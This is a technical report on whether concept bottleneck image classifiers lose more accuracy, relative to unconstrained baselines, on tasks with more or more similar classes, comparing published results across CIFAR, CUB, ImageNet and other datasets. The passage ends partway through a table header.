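# Does the accuracy gap of concept bottleneck models grow with the number and similarity of classes?

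## What is the accuracy gap, and what makes a classification task large or fine-grained?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as one of 200 bird species. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which turn pixels into a class through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers computed along the way have no named meaning. A concept bottleneck model first scores the image for a list of concepts, which are named properties such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. It usually classifies somewhat fewer images correctly than a network without this constraint, and this difference is called the accuracy gap.

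It matters whether the gap widens on larger and more fine-grained tasks because, if it does, people with the hardest problems give up the most accuracy to use a model whose reasoning they can check.

### From a photograph to a species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and revived an older idea. Researchers had built classifiers on named attributes around 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them, which left the impression that using concepts reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues tried the idea again on two tasks. One used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape as the concepts.

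Suppose a concept bottleneck model is given a photograph of a male cardinal, a red bird with a pointed crest. The model's backbone, a network already trained on many images, turns the pixels into D numbers called features. The features carry a lot of information about the picture, but they have no names. The next stage turns them into K concept scores, which together form the concept layer. If there were only three concepts, the scores might be 0.9 for "red belly", 0.8 for "crest on head" and 0.1 for "black wing".

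The label predictor then turns concept scores into a class. It is usually linear, meaning that for each class it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. If the cardinal's weights are 1, 2 and −2, its total is 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 2.3. The scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings and no crest, might have weights of 1, −2 and 2, which give a total of 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.2 = −0.5. The model computes a total for each of the C classes and picks the class with the highest.

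In this example, "red belly" adds 0.9 to both birds' totals, so it helps distinguish either bird from a crow but not from the other. If the list lacked the crest and the black wing, only slight differences in redness would remain to separate the two species. A person can also correct a score. If the crest score had come out at 0.1, the totals would have tied at 0.9, and anyone who could see the crest could have broken the tie by raising that score.

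In the notation of *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026), a concept bottleneck model computes features z = g(x) from the image x, concept scores c = h(z) from the features, and the predicted class ŷ = f(c) from the scores. The bottleneck is the requirement that ŷ depend on x only through c. An unconstrained classifier on the same features can use any difference between two birds that those features capture, even one that has no name.

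### Where the concepts come from

The first bird models took their concepts from attributes that annotators had marked on every photograph in CUB. Because the marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were marked as having black wings, they labeled all crows that way. Such labels are expensive, which is one reason later work turned to language models.

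Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, asked GPT-3 to describe each class and collected 500 sentences per class. They cut the sentences into short phrases, removed the class names, and by default kept 50 phrases per class, favouring phrases that fit few classes and differ from one another. CLIP, a vision-language model that maps images and texts into one shared space, scores how well each phrase fits an image, so nobody has to label concepts by hand.

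Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also took phrases from GPT-3, but they trained a layer on top of an arbitrary backbone, not necessarily CLIP, to imitate CLIP's scores. They also set most of the label predictor's weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The average number of non-zero weights per class, or effective concepts per class, roughly measures how much a person has to read to follow one decision.

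*Discover-then-Name* (2024) starts without a list of concepts. It first finds recurring patterns in CLIP's features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each set of features as a mixture of a few such patterns. It then gives each pattern the name whose text embedding lies closest to it, though even the closest name may not fit well. A linear classifier predicts the class from these patterns.

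A concept score is a continuous number, so it can carry more information than its name suggests, wherever the name came from. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) gives the example of a "curved beak" score that tracks signs of the species elsewhere in the picture. The label predictor learns to use that score as evidence of the species, so a person who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the predictor a value with a different meaning. Class information beyond what the named concepts mean is called leakage. It tends to raise accuracy, so a small accuracy gap doesn't prove that the named concepts were enough to identify the class.

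### Measuring the loss

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of an unconstrained baseline minus that of the concept bottleneck model, in percentage points, so a positive gap means the concept model is less accurate. The gap depends on the choice of baseline, and the most useful choice is a matched one, built on the same backbone and data as the concept model. This is usually a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's D features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) define the gap this way in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, and add that it discourages practitioners from using concept models where accuracy is critical. Yang and colleagues also use the linear probe as their main comparison. Koh and colleagues instead compared their models with a whole network trained end to end without concepts.

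The choice of baseline can determine whether a concept model appears to lose or gain accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues say the loss is worst "on more complex datasets". On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, their concept model reaches 65.13%, about 5 points below the 70.10% of a standard model, whose accuracy they took from earlier work. But they also trained a baseline on unnamed features with the same limit of 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. It reaches 58.34%, almost 7 points below the concept model. The first comparison measures the combined effect of using concepts and a sparse label predictor, while the second removes the effect of sparsity.

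Even with the baseline fixed, a loss in accuracy can be measured in more than one way. Suppose accuracy falls from 98% to 97% on an easy task and from 60% to 57% on a hard one. The hard task loses more in percentage points (3 versus 1) and as a share of baseline accuracy (5% versus about 1%). But errors per hundred images rise from 2 to 3 on the easy task, an increase of 50%, and from 40 to 43 on the hard one, an increase of 7.5%. Measured by the relative increase in errors, the easy task does worse.

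The drop in percentage points and the drop as a share of baseline accuracy can also rank tasks differently. A fall from 95% to 91% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 37%, but smaller as a share of the baseline. The choice of measure matters because tasks with many similar classes tend to have low baseline accuracy, and so high baseline error. Measuring the gap as relative growth in errors makes it look smaller on these tasks, while measuring it as the share of accuracy lost makes it look larger. Whether the gap appears to grow can therefore depend on the measure, even when the accuracies are the same.

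### Many classes, similar classes

A task is large when C, the number of classes, is high. "Fine-grained" is harder to define. The survey *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2021) reserves the term for classes that are subordinate categories of one broader category, such as species of bird or models of car. Such classes differ only slightly, while images within one class vary a lot in pose, scale and rotation. In *Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019), Cui, Gu and colleagues criticized the lack of a precise definition and proposed treating granularity as a matter of degree.

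Seven datasets come up again and again in work on concept bottleneck models or on fine-grained recognition:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Kind of distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | Everyday objects and animals, mostly unlike |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | Objects and animals, in 20 groups of five related classes |
| CUB | 200 | about 30 | Species of bird |
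| Stanford Cars | 196 | about 42 | Makes and models of car |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | about 67 | Models of aircraft |
| Places365 | 365 | roughly 2,700 to 5,500 | Kinds of scene |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | Mixed, from unlike objects to closely related animals |

The figures per class are averages, mostly calculated from the dataset sizes that Cui and colleagues list. For Places365, Oikarinen and colleagues give only a range of one to two million training images. Papers also split the data differently. Yang and colleagues, for example, count 102 aircraft classes and train on 3,334 images, about half the usual number, because they set the rest aside for tuning.

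ImageNet is a large general dataset that also contains a sizeable fine-grained one, because 181 of its 1,000 classes are mammals, according to *SELECT* (2024).

The rows of this table are hard to compare because several things change at once. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the number of classes rises tenfold and the number of training images per class falls tenfold. The bird, car and aircraft datasets have the most similar classes and also the fewest images per class. The number of images per class can change the gap by itself. Averaged over eleven datasets, the concept model of Yang and colleagues beats the linear probe by 11.7 points when both are trained on one image per class, and trails it by 1.7 points when both are trained on all the images.

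The models also differ from row to row. Oikarinen and colleagues used 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 4,505 for ImageNet, because each class adds its own phrases. Their backbone was CLIP's image encoder for the two CIFAR datasets, a network trained on birds for CUB, and a network trained on ImageNet for the other two.

The classic attempt to separate the effects of class count and similarity predates these models. In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) tested four classifiers of the time, none of them a neural network, on an early, much larger release of ImageNet. They first raised the number of classes. The best accuracy fell from 34% on 200 randomly chosen classes to 6.4% on 10,184. Accuracy therefore fell by a factor of about five while the number of classes rose about fifty-fold, which would have made random guessing fifty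 times less accurate. Their explanation is that only a few classes are easily confused with the correct one. A classifier is more likely to mistake a German shepherd for a husky than for a dishrag.

They then measured how closely packed the classes are using WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that linguists built without considering images. The distance h(i, j) between two classes is the height of the lowest category that contains both, where a category's height is the longest path from it down to an entry with no subcategories. A sailboat is at distance 6 from any kind of aircraft and is closer than that to a ship. The density of a set of classes is the mean of h(i, j) over all pairs, and a smaller mean indicates a denser set.

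Density predicted difficulty surprisingly well. The classifiers were more than three times as accurate on 200 random classes as on 134 kinds of fungus, even though the fungus set had fewer classes. The order of difficulty of the small test sets was the same for all four methods, so the effect does not depend on one algorithm.

One fault of the measure, which Deng and colleagues point out, is that WordNet files tuna once under food and once under fish, so two closely related classes end up far apart. The averaging is probably a bigger problem. If one draws 7,000 classes at random instead of 200, the average distance between pairs stays about the same, but each class gets closer to the one most similar to it, and similar classes cause most of the confusion. So even a random draw can't raise the number of classes without also changing their similarity.

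The direction is the same with modern networks. *Few-Class Arena* (2024) reports that networks trained and tested on fewer classes are more accurate, and that the difficulty of the dataset also matters. But these findings are about accuracy, and applying them to the gap requires further evidence. If a linear probe and a concept model both lose 30 points of accuracy between a small task and a large one, the task has become much harder but the gap is unchanged.

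Cui and colleagues measure class similarity from the images. For each image, they rank all classes by how far the image's features lie from the most central example of each class. An image scores 1 if its own class ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if third, and so on. They average these scores and rescale the result to run from 0 for the finest-grained dataset to 1 for the coarsest. The final score depends on the backbone that extracts the features, which seems right, since birds that look identical to most people look different to a birdwatcher. It also depends a little on the number of classes, because adding a class can lower the correct class's rank but never raise it.

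By this measure, Cui and colleagues could pick ten species from CUB that are easier to tell apart than the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A dataset's reputation as fine-grained is therefore a poor guide to how similar any small subset of its classes is. A cleaner test of similarity keeps the number of classes fixed and deliberately varies how similar they are. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes such a pair for concept models, with ten ImageNet classes of unlike objects and ten dog breeds, among them three retrievers, a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog.

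## What gaps have been reported from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet?

Oikarinen and colleagues wrote that earlier concept models lose the most accuracy on complex datasets, and the figures they cited fit this claim. For example, the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which could also use CLIP to score its concepts, trailed its baseline by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.1 points on CIFAR-100.

A common explanation is that useful concepts become harder to find. Mumuni and Mumuni's survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that naming an attribute that separates a "girl" from a "woman" in CIFAR-100 is much harder than naming one that separates a "ship" from a "bird" in CIFAR-10. Oikarinen and colleagues had the same difficulty on ImageNet, where telling two species of snake apart may depend on patterns too fine to put into words.

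This explanation is mainly about similar classes, since a task could have a thousand classes and still offer an obvious attribute for each. "Complex" usually covers both the number and the similarity of classes, so the claim needs checking against measured gaps. Later papers most often reuse the results of Oikarinen and colleagues' own model, the Label-free concept bottleneck model.

### How the Label-free model works

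The first step produces a list of concepts. For each class, GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognizing it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Filters then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases that nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, and phrases that CLIP barely detects in the training images. In one run for CIFAR-10, GPT-3 supplied 177 phrases and the filters kept 147. They removed "a cat" because cat is a class, "4 wheels" because the list already had "four wheels", and "passengers" because CLIP barely detected them in the images.

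In the second step, the backbone computes features f(x) for every training image x, and CLIP scores every phrase against every image.

The third step fits a matrix W, with K rows and D columns, that gives the concept scores c = W f(x). For each concept, these scores should rise and fall across the training images as CLIP's scores do. The method measures this match by rescaling both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cubing every value, and taking the cosine similarity of the results. Cubing gives far more weight to images that show the concept strongly, since a value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays at 1. The method then drops any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on held-out images. In the CIFAR-10 run, this removed five more phrases, including "a coffee mug", and left 142.

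The fourth step trains the label predictor on the concept scores. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a penalty on weight size that pushes most weights to exactly zero.

### Five datasets and three ways to rank them

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the model on five datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent. A "sparse" classifier keeps only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, and a "dense" one has no such limit.

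| Dataset | Baseline, dense | Baseline, sparse | Concept model, sparse | Concept model, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 | 87.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 | 67.93 |
| CUB | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 | 74.25 |
| Places365 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 | 48.25 |
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 | 74.09 |

The next table shows the accuracy gap between the dense baseline and the sparse concept model in percentage points, as a share of baseline accuracy, and as the increase in the number of errors.

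| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Gap in points | Share of accuracy lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 2.4 | 2.7% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 5.0 | 7.1% | 17% |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 2.4 | 3.1% | 10% |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 4.9 | 10.0% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 4.2 | 5.5% | 18% |

The accuracy gap does not follow the number of classes by any of the three measures. In percentage points, accuracy falls most on CIFAR-100 and Places365, and less on ImageNet, which has far more classes. As a share of accuracy, the loss is largest on Places365 and smallest on CIFAR-10. Errors, however, grow the most on CIFAR-10 and the least on Places365, because the CIFAR-10 baseline makes so few errors that a 2.4-point loss increases them by a fifth. The loss on CUB, whose 200 classes are all birds, is small by every measure.

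The concept model's accuracy varied across three training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.29 points, so the accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10 and CUB are too close to rank, as are those on CIFAR-100 and Places365.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come closest to a fair comparison, because the backbone, image size and number of training images are the same. The gap grows from 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 to 5.0 on CIFAR-100, although the bottleneck increases the error rate by a smaller proportion on CIFAR-100. The comparison still doesn't isolate the number of classes, since CIFAR-100 also has classes that are more alike and a tenth as many training images per class.

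### What else changed between the datasets

The limit on weights accounts for much of the gap. When Oikarinen and colleagues removed it from the concept model, the gap shrank to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100, 0.3 on Places365 and 2.0 on ImageNet. On CUB it stayed at about 2.4, which they attribute to overfitting. This changed the ranking, so that CUB had the largest gap and Places365 almost none. They don't recommend the dense version, because its ten most important concepts explain almost none of a decision.

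The number of concepts also varied, though this probably matters less. The model had about 13 concepts per class on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on ImageNet. On CUB it had only 1.1, because Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 only for important features, but CUB still has one of the two smallest gaps. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a longer list directly by giving the Label-free model as many concepts as their own model. This added 559 concepts on CUB and raised accuracy by 0.08 points. On ImageNet it added 366 and raised accuracy by 0.14 points. They attribute the small gains to the sparse label predictor, which uses only a few concepts per class, however many are available.

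The change of backbone between datasets is a more serious problem. The ResNet-18 used for CUB and the ResNet-50 used for ImageNet had already learned to separate the classes in their datasets. CLIP's ResNet-50, used for both CIFAR tasks, had not, and neither had the ImageNet-trained network used for Places365.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check how much this matters. It presents a model whose entire concept list can be replaced with little retraining. To compare it with earlier work, Du, Dou and colleagues retrained the Label-free model on all five datasets with a single backbone, then again with a stronger one, and trained an unconstrained baseline in both cases. The table gives the Label-free model's gaps in points.

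| Dataset | Original mix of backbones | CLIP ResNet-50 for all | CLIP ViT-L/14 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| CUB | 2.4 | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| Places365 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet | 4.2 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 gaps barely change with CLIP's ResNet-50, which is reassuring because Oikarinen and colleagues had copied those two baselines from an earlier paper. The CUB gap changes the most, from one of the smallest to by far the largest. Its small size in the original table was therefore due in large part to a backbone trained on birds.

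The gap doesn't follow the number of classes even when all the datasets use the same backbone. CIFAR-10 has the smallest gap in both new columns, but the other four datasets have no consistent order. ImageNet has the second-largest gap with the ResNet-50 and the second-smallest with ViT-L/14, a larger and more accurate network.

The 14-point loss on CUB reflects the sparsity of the classifier as well as the use of concepts. With the same ResNet-50, a sparse classifier on unnamed features loses even more, 17.7 points on CUB and 16.1 on ImageNet. In the original experiment, where the backbones had been trained on those tasks, the same kind of sparsity lowered the baseline's accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.8 points. This is probably because a network trained on birds has features that are each highly informative about particular species, so thirty of them are enough, while a general-purpose network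 spreads the same information over many more features.

The accuracy gap also depends on the design of the concept model. The flexible model of Du and colleagues loses 7.5 points on CUB, about half as much as the Label-free model loses with the same ResNet-50 and a similar number of effective concepts per class.

### Other concept models with matched baselines

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2025) compares several concept models on CUB, Places365 and ImageNet. For each dataset, it uses a backbone trained on that dataset, which removes one of the differences in the original Label-free experiment.

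Their own model derives its concepts from the backbone's features instead of a list of phrases. It uses non-negative matrix factorization to break the features down into recurring patterns, and treats each pattern as a concept. An image's score for a concept is the cosine similarity between its features and the pattern. A selection step can then keep the highest few scores and set the rest to zero before they are passed to the label predictor. On ImageNet, this leaves 42 of 3,000 concepts active for an average image. The patterns come with example images instead of names, so a person or another model has to name them.

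Without the selection step, the gap shrinks as the number of classes grows, from 1.6 points on CUB to 1.3 on Places365 and 1.1 on ImageNet. With selection, the gaps are 1.7, 2.5 and 1.6. Schrodi and colleagues also tested VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check which concepts are visible in an image. With a limit of five effective concepts per class, its gap grows with the number of classes, from 1.3 points on CUB to 2.0 on Places365 and 2.1 on ImageNet. The datasets and backbones are the same in each case, so whether the gap grows or shrinks here depends on the concept model.

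The retrained Label-free model has gaps of 2.3, 3.0 and 2.8 points. Its gap on ImageNet was 4.2 points in the original experiment. Both experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the backbone, but the new one has a baseline accuracy of 80.9% instead of 76.13%. The better-trained network may account for the smaller gap, although the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Schrodi and colleagues set the number of concepts in proportion to the number of classes and found that accuracy rises with the number of concepts on all three datasets. Xie and colleagues saw only a tiny improvement, but the results may differ because Schrodi and colleagues tried lists as short as half a concept per class, where each added concept probably helps more, and used a different kind of concept.

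Xie and colleagues' model adds a second set of concepts and a second label predictor for broader categories, such as "dog" above "Tibetan mastiff", and trains the two predictors to agree. With the same backbones and baselines as the original Label-free experiment, its accuracy gaps are 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, 1.4 on CUB, 1.0 on Places365 and 0.6 on ImageNet. ImageNet has the most classes but ties for the smallest gap. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, because details of training can shift the result by a few tenths of a point. For example, removing the sparsity limit lowers the model's ImageNet accuracy from 75.54% to 75.18%, even though it gives the label predictor more freedom.

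ImageNet also allows a test that changes only the backbone and keeps the classes the same. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis) applied one method to 40 ImageNet classifiers. The method first trains a small network to map a classifier's features into the space of a text encoder, so that comparing an image with the 1,000 class names gives the same class probabilities as the original classifier.

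Once images and text share an embedding space, the method can score an image for any word. Sammani and colleagues use 20,000 common English words as concepts, after removing class names, their synonyms and their parent categories. The label predictor needs no training, because the weight between a concept and a class is the similarity of their text embeddings.

The mapping lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, so most of the loss comes from the concepts. With a ResNet-50, accuracy falls from 76.13% to 75.80% after the mapping and to 73.9% once the prediction passes through the concepts, a total gap of 2.2 points. Across thirteen of the classifiers, the gap ranges from 1.1 to 2.2 points and tends to be smaller for more accurate ones. BeiT-L/16, a large network with a baseline accuracy of 87.34%, loses 1.1 points.

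The better network loses half as many points as the ResNet-50, but it also makes about half as many errors to begin with, so errors grow by 9% in both cases. The increase varies more across the other pairs, from 8% to 14%, but the gap in points clearly depends on the backbone even when the task is identical.

The choice of method has an even larger effect on the gap. For a ResNet-50 with a baseline of 76.13% on ImageNet, the gap is 4.2 points with the Label-free model, 2.2 with the method of Sammani and colleagues and 0.6 with that of Xie and colleagues. This 3.6-point spread is larger than the difference in gap between any two datasets in the original Label-free results. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, the concept model in *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) beats a linear probe on ImageNet by 0.6 points, so its gap is negative.

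### Why scores from different backbones are not gaps

Papers on concept models often collect accuracies from earlier work in one table. Tapli and colleagues do this for three models, using published figures for two of them. This report adds the backbones.

| Concept model | Backbone | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.82 | 81.00 | not given | 83.97 |
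| Oikarinen and colleagues | Differs by dataset | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |
| Tapli and colleagues | Perception Encoder; ResNet-18 for CUB | 92.50 | 86.73 | 54.64 | 81.56 |

On CIFAR-100, the newest model scores 27 points above the Label-free model, but this difference is larger than the accuracy recovered from the bottleneck. When Du and colleagues switched the Label-free model from CLIP's ResNet-50 to ViT-L/14, its accuracy rose by 17 points, from 64.62% to 81.98%. The baseline rose by almost as much, so the gap only fell from 5.6 to 5.0 points.

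Tapli and colleagues' own experiments on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, show the same thing. A linear probe, which uses no concepts, scores 91.30% on a ResNet and 96.56% on the Perception Encoder, a recent and much stronger backbone. Two of their concept models have nearly the same accuracy but different gaps. The one using the Perception Encoder scores 93.56%, which is 3.0 points below its linear probe. The one using another backbone, Franca, scores 93.66%, which is only 0.4 points below its linear probe's 94.10%.

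A high score can also come with a large gap. The 54.64% on Places365 is the best in the summary table, but when Tapli and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for that dataset, their concept model reached 35.44% and the linear probe 47.33%, a gap of 11.9 points. They put a non-linear layer before the concepts to stop the model from acting as an ordinary linear probe. This makes the bottleneck more restrictive than in the Label-free model.

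Even two networks with the same architecture may not be comparable. The concept model that reaches 86.73% on CUB uses a ResNet-18, but Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.70% for an unconstrained ResNet-18 trained on birds. A concept layer is unlikely to add ten points, so the two networks were probably trained differently.

Mumuni and Mumuni observe that several concept models beat the "standard" baseline by a wide margin, and infer that vision-language models and language models can improve accuracy on difficult tasks. One of their examples scores 80.02% on CUB, 3.3 points above the baseline. But that concept model uses CLIP's ViT-L/14, while the baseline is the much weaker ResNet-18 trained on birds. Du and colleagues measured 85.22% for an unconstrained classifier on ViT-L/14, about 5 points above the concept model.

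## Does the gap grow with the number of classes?

Yang and colleagues provide the best comparison for this question. They ran one concept model, LaBo, on eleven datasets with 7 to 1,000 classes and compared it with a linear probe, using CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the backbone for both on every dataset. This removes the change of backbone that distorted the original Label-free results, but the similarity of the classes and the number of training images still vary between datasets.

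### How LaBo chooses 50 concepts per class

LaBo scores each of GPT-3's candidate phrases by how few classes it fits. For a phrase c and a class y, it averages CLIP's similarity score between the phrase and each training image of y. It then divides this average by the sum of the averages for all classes, which gives shares p(y|c) that add up to 1. The phrase's discriminability score is D(c) = Σ p(y|c) log p(y|c), summed over the classes. A phrase that fitted only one class would score 0, the maximum, and a phrase that fitted only ten classes, all equally, would score −2.3.

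LaBo also selects for variety. It measures how similar each candidate phrase is to its closest match among the phrases already chosen, and adds up these similarities. The total, called coverage, is high when every candidate is similar to at least one chosen phrase, so a fifth way of describing a yellow beak adds little. LaBo builds the list one phrase at a time, each time adding the phrase that most increases a weighted sum of discriminability and coverage.

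At the default of 50 phrases per class, the concept layer grows from 500 concepts on CIFAR-10 to 50,000 on ImageNet. LaBo therefore tests what happens when the number of concepts can grow in proportion to the number of classes. CUB and Flower-102 are exceptions, with ten and about twenty concepts per class. This probably lowers their accuracy only slightly, since going from ten to fifty concepts per class raises average accuracy by only about one point.

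LaBo's label predictor has no sparsity limit. A softmax makes all the weights for each class positive, so each class can use every concept in the layer, including phrases written for other classes. LaBo's gap therefore includes no loss from sparsity, which made up much of the Label-free model's gap.

### Eleven datasets, from 7 classes to 1,000

The table gives accuracy in percent when both classifiers train on all the available images.

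| Dataset | Classes are kinds of | Classes | Linear probe | LaBo | Gap in points | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Skin lesion | 7 | 83.18 | 81.39 | 1.79 | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Object or animal | 10 | 98.10 | 97.75 | 0.35 | 18% |
| RESISC45 | Satellite scene | 45 | 94.98 | 91.22 | 3.76 | 75% |
| DTD | Texture | 47 | 81.68 | 77.30 | 4.38 | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Object or animal | 100 | 87.48 | 86.04 | 1.44 | 12% |
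| Food-101 | Dish | 101 | 93.17 | 92.45 | 0.72 | 11% |
| UCF-101 | Human action | 101 | 90.67 | 90.11 | 0.56 | 6% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft | 102 | 64.03 | 61.42 | 2.61 | 7% |
| Flower-102 | Flower | 102 | 99.45 | 99.35 | 0.10 | 18% |
| CUB | Bird | 200 | 84.54 | 81.90 | 2.64 | 17% |
| ImageNet | Object or animal | 1,000 | 83.90 | 83.97 | −0.07 | 0% |

The gap does not rise steadily with the number of classes. On the three datasets of objects and animals, it grows from 0.35 points with 10 classes to 1.44 with 100, but disappears with 1,000. The two largest gaps are on the datasets of textures and satellite scenes, which have fewer than 50 classes each.

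Five of the datasets have between 100 and 102 classes, and their gaps range from 0.10 points for flowers to 2.61 for aircraft. This spread is more than half the full range in the table, and the number of classes can't explain it.

Across these eleven datasets, the Spearman rank correlation between class count and gap is −0.3, so tasks with more classes have slightly smaller gaps, if anything. The correlation is 1 if ranking the datasets by class count and by gap gives the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. When the gap is measured as growth in errors instead of in points, the correlation is −0.5.

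Eleven datasets are too few to show much, however. If class count and gap were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.3 about a third of the time. A correlation would have to reach about 0.62 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 0.4, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The result also depends heavily on ImageNet, without which the correlation is −0.1.

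Most of the individual gaps are fairly reliable. *V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reran the linear probe and LaBo on ten of the datasets, three times each. On nine of them, the gap was within about 0.3 points of the original. On satellite scenes it fell from 3.8 to 2.8 points, and both accuracies varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The gap on skin lesions is also somewhat uncertain, because it amounts to 18 of the 1,005 test images.

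The ImageNet result could make LaBo look better than it is. Yang and colleagues measured it on the development set, the same 50,000 images they used to tune the models, and LaBo had more settings to tune than the probe did. The other ten datasets have both development and test figures, and their gap averages 1.7 points on the development images and 1.8 on the test images. So the advantage from tuning is probably too small to hide an ImageNet loss of two or three points.

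The probe and LaBo also use slightly different features. CLIP's last step projects image features into the space it shares with text. The probe uses the features from before this step, while LaBo has to use the projected ones to compare images with phrases. Any information lost in the projection therefore adds to LaBo's gap, even though the concepts don't cause that loss. This difference puts LaBo at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why the gap vanishes on ImageNet.

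### When each class has few training images

In this comparison, CIFAR-100 has 450 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,280, so the extra images might explain ImageNet's smaller gap. Yang and colleagues also trained both classifiers on the same small number of images per class. The table gives the gap in points.

| Training images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Mean of eleven datasets |
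|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −28.6 | −23.5 | −8.8 | −11.7 |
| 2 | −10.5 | −8.5 | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| All | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

With 16 images per class, the gap rises from 1.0 point with 10 classes to 2.5 points with 100, and stays at 2.5 with 1,000. Across all eleven datasets, the rank correlation between the number of classes and the gap is −0.4. The largest loss, 6.0 points, is on the skin lesion dataset, which has the fewest classes.

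LaBo's 2.5-point gap on ImageNet disappears when it trains on the full training set. A plausible reason for the gap is that 16 images per class may be too few to set the weights of the label predictor well. The predictor has one weight for every pair of class and concept, which makes 5,000 weights for CIFAR-10 and 50 million for ImageNet.

With one image per class, LaBo beats the probe on ten of the eleven datasets. It starts with an advantage because its initial weights are higher for the phrases GPT-3 wrote about each class, while the probe learns only from the images. The exception is Flower-102, where LaBo is 6.0 points behind. Yang and colleagues found that much of what GPT-3 wrote about flowers, such as scientific names and plant families, was not visual.

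LaBo's head start shrinks on the larger object datasets, from 28.6 points on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 on ImageNet. ImageNet is the worst of the three for LaBo at every training size up to eight images per class. So the gap grows somewhat with the number of classes when images are scarce, at least among everyday objects. Across all eleven datasets, though, the rank correlation between the number of classes and the gap is only 0.2 with one image per class.

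### Other concept models on the same datasets

Gong and colleagues tested a concept model that takes its concepts from the images instead of from a language model's descriptions of each class. They used the same eleven datasets and image split, with CLIP's ViT-L/14, and compared their results with the linear probe figures that Yang and colleagues had published.

Like *Discover-then-Name*, it starts from the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in CLIP's image features. For each pattern, it collects the 20 images that show the pattern most strongly. A vision-language model describes these images, and another language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases and rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for how visible and useful it is. The method keeps only phrases that score above 6.

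The next step selects phrases whose text embeddings can together rebuild the image features. It adds one phrase at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the remaining error, and skips any phrase that a combination of earlier ones could replace. The model then approximates an image's features I as a weighted sum of phrase embeddings, I ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …, whose weights are the concept scores. It discards whatever the sum misses and trains a linear classifier on the rebuilt features. Every step after the scores is linear, so each phrase contributes separately to each class's total.

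The table compares this model with two others that Gong and colleagues list. Res-CBM starts from a set of concepts and keeps adding new ones to make up for what the set lacks. V2C-CBM, by He and colleagues, builds phrases from common English words and keeps those that CLIP can detect in a collection of unlabeled images. All gaps are in points and use the same linear probe.

| Dataset | Classes | Res-CBM | V2C-CBM | Gong and colleagues |
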